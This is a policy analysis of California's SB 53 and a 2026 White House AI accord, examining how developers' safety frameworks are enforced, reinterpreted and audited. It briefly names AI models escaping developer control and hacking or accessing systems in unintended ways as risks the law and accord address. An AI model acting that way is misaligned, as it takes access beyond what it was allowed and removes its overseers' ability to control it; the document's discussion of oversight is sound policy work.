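The California Legislature noted in SB 53's findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The law makes that practice a legal duty.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million in the previous year; smaller ones owe a shorter report at launch |
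| Framework | Write it, publish it, implement it and comply with it |
| Changes | Review the framework yearly; publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| New models | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the day of deployment |
| Statements | Say nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework |
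| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
| Enforcement | Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. "Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

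#### Changing the framework

A developer can weaken its framework whenever it likes, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The statute doesn't settle which version applies in the meantime. Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its framework on 1 June, launches a model without it on 10 June and publishes the change on 30 June. The company would say that it complied with the framework as amended. The Attorney General could answer that the old version was the only one the public knew about at launch. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish changes before they take effect is stricter than the statute.

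The duty also covers only a "material modification". In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for insiders and called this a minor revision. Under SB 53, a court might have to decide whether a change like that was material.

#### False statements and good faith

SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. According to another analysis from the California State Assembly, lawmakers added this exception in late amendments that also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

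SB 53's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its conduct. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard in wording that could reasonably mean two things. The company chooses the easier meaning, skips the safeguard and announces that it has complied. If a court later prefers the other meaning, the exception may excuse the announcement, but not the company's failure to follow its framework. The court could still take the company's honesty into account when setting the penalty for that failure.

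Ambiguity is therefore riskier for a company under SB 53 than in a voluntary text. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could treat ambiguous wording as a reason to follow its own understanding. If it did the same with a framework that the law requires it to follow, a court might reject that understanding.

#### How strong is the threat?

The financial penalty is small. A million dollars is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the framework duties apply, and a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long-running failure might cost much more than a million dollars or only slightly more. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents and embarrass the company in front of customers, which may worry executives more than the fine.

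Campaigners can't sue for the penalty. If the Attorney General doesn't act, no court will rule on the company's reading under this part of the law. People can still sue under other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident that relies on a computer fraud statute.

Employees may help the Attorney General learn about violations. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report the company with reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

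### Why the law doesn't make frameworks strict

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, list the tests a model must pass or require a company to stop at any point.

Suppose two developers discover that their new models could help someone make a biological weapon, and neither has adequate safeguards. The first wrote in its framework that it would halt deployment in this situation. The second wrote that its executives would review the evidence and take whatever measures they considered appropriate. If both review the evidence and launch, the first has violated SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, although the danger is the same.

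Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The legislators acknowledged this limit when they wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

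There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide what goes in their safety frameworks. Legislators would have found it difficult to write good safety tests in 2025, and models have improved so quickly that those tests might already be useless. But as a result, SB 53 can't stop a company from writing a lax framework, though it can stop the company from reinterpreting a strict one.

Under the EU code of practice, the AI Office can consider whether a signatory's framework is good enough, not just whether the company follows it. The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code, so a developer can't reduce its obligations by writing a less demanding framework.

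OpenAI had asked California to accept federal agreements and the EU code as substitutes for state requirements. SB 53, as enacted, allows a much narrower substitution. A developer can follow designated federal rules instead of the state's rules on reporting incidents, if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. If it then breaks the federal rules, it also breaks SB 53. Signing an agreement isn't enough to qualify for the substitution, which doesn't extend to the framework.

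### The Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment is far shorter than SB 53 and depends on the companies' willingness to follow it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to do four things:

1. Implement "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that ensure the models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
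2. Empower an internal team to make sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems are fixed.

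The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. But unlike the White House signatories of 2023, they committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

Under the third promise, an auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", which means measuring them against the company's own intentions. If a company intends its controls to catch only the crudest cyberattacks, and they do, the auditor can give a favourable report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could approve six different standards. The reports go to the board committee, and the text contains no promise to publish them.

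Common standards would help, but Crowell & Moring warn that competitors who meet to write them may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A company could sincerely cite the antitrust risk as a reason to keep its own definition of "robust".

#### Is it "morally binding"?

President Trump described the document as "morally binding". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he also called it "almost like a constitution". Courts normally interpret a constitution, but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for this document.

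A moral obligation can still matter because the signatories are a small group, they made their promises in public, and each has rivals who would gladly point out a failure. But that pressure works only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken its word. They can feasibly check whether it has hired an auditor, but checking whether its controls are robust is much harder. Moral pressure also has little effect on companies that stayed out. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

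#### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, government officials met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports what the White House announced afterwards.

| Step | Deadline | How firmly the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
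| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The signatories "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the board committee | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to |

The announcement didn't name any auditors, and the signatories don't appear to have publicly named any by then. At least some probably hadn't hired auditors yet, since they were still agreeing to do so.

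The dates make the document easier to enforce in public. Anyone can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is, and the company can't answer by discussing what "robust" means. The wording is less encouraging, because the companies promised robust controls in September and the December announcement refers to "minimum" standards. A minimum can be demanding, so the change doesn't yet narrow the promise, but readers could check whether it does later if the companies published the standards. The timetable also allows a company to hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit.

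### Could a broken promise count as deception?

Some people argue that the Joint Commitment has legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* describes the FTC's test, from a 1983 policy statement. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, to their detriment, on a point that matters to them. Implied claims and half-truths can qualify, even if they mislead only a significant minority of consumers. The FTC has long used the same reasoning against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

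The argument is strongest when a company makes a specific false claim. If a signatory told its customers in March 2027 that it complied with the Joint Commitment but had no outside auditor, that would be a false statement about an existing fact. If it signed in September and did nothing, the argument would require the FTC to treat the signature as a continuing claim. If it hired an auditor but had weak controls, it would argue that "robust" is a matter of opinion.

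The FTC would also need to show that the promise matters to consumers. The signatories' own statements weaken the defence a company might raise, that people choose a chatbot for its price and quality without having heard of the Joint Commitment. The text links safe development to building "trust with customers and the public", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended.

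#### Would the FTC bring a case?

The FTC's recent conduct is mixed evidence on whether it would act against a company that broke a voluntary commitment. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told the FTC to review earlier investigations so that they don't "unduly burden AI innovation". But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency has cut back cases about what AI products can do while continuing to pursue false claims about them. A case over a broken promise fits fairly well with the false-claims cases.

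In July 2026, the FTC proposed treating an implied promise as a claim to consumers. It argued that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly alters the answers to satisfy a state law may be deceiving them. If an implied promise of accuracy can support a case, a signed promise to hire an auditor should support one at least as well. The FTC could be accused of reading companies' promises selectively if it enforced the implied promise and ignored the signed one.

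The FTC is investigating AI labs, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation the day after the signing, too soon for it to concern a breach of the Joint Commitment. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant partly to keep America ahead in AI. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models. Trump signed the Joint Commitment and opposes new federal legislation, so his administration might not want to announce that the commitment had failed.

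The Cato Institute finds the idea of FTC enforcement promising but worries that officials could interpret "robust" harshly for a company they dislike. The Joint Commitment doesn't limit what the government may do to a company that falls short, or state whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. This uncertainty would let the government, as well as companies, read the promise in its own favour.

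Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The deception argument is legally sound for the simplest failures, such as claiming to have an auditor who doesn't exist, but it is a poor substitute for a rule about how good the controls must be.

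### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

The main objection to enforcement is that it penalizes ambitious commitments. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for continuing past a threshold if it promised to halt there, but not if it promised only to consider halting, so a cautious lawyer would advise making the weaker promise.

Developers' conduct gives this objection some support. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic said the voluntary policy would describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI also has a separate legal framework, which omits the disputed clause on misalignment safeguards.

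Anthropic's explanation is reasonable. A company that could be fined over any sentence in its policy might stop publishing its more tentative plans, and separate documents let it keep publishing them. The split also benefits Anthropic, since its most ambitious promises are now in the document that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow.

The separation isn't complete, however, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic's voluntary policy described a safeguard as already in place when it wasn't, the Attorney General could sue, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic to do everything that policy says it intends to do.

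The law probably didn't cause companies to weaken their promises, either. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their exceptions about competitors before SB 53 passed. When Anthropic dropped most of its pause pledge, the pledge was already in a document that the law didn't require the company to follow. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before the law took effect.

#### Is a modest promise worth more?

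Even if enforcement does make companies promise less, the public may be better off, because people base decisions on these promises. A legislator who believes that developers will stop at a dangerous threshold may think a law unnecessary, and an employee may join a company for the same reason. If the company later claims that its promise to stop was conditional, both have lost time and can't easily undo their choices. A company that promises only to publish its test results on launch day, and always does so, is less reassuring but gives people more reliable information. Legislators can see that it hasn't promised to stop and decide whether to require it.

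Ambitious promises also help critics hold the people who made them to account, which this argument leaves out. Dissidents in the Soviet bloc could use the Helsinki Final Act because their governments had promised far more in it than they intended to deliver. Similarly, when Anthropic changed course, critics could quote the promise to pause in its 2023 policy. Anthropic had to explain itself in public, and it would have had less to explain if it had never made that promise.

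Modest promises can also become worthless. A promise to "review risks as appropriate" is easy to keep but gives outsiders almost nothing to rely on. On balance, a modest promise that a company keeps is worth more than an ambitious one it reinterprets, but only if the modest promise requires something the company might prefer not to do. A law that lets companies decide what their frameworks contain can't guarantee that. Legislators could preserve both modest and ambitious promises by setting a minimum for the framework that the law mandates, letting companies promise more in a separate document, and requiring them to list the differences between the two.
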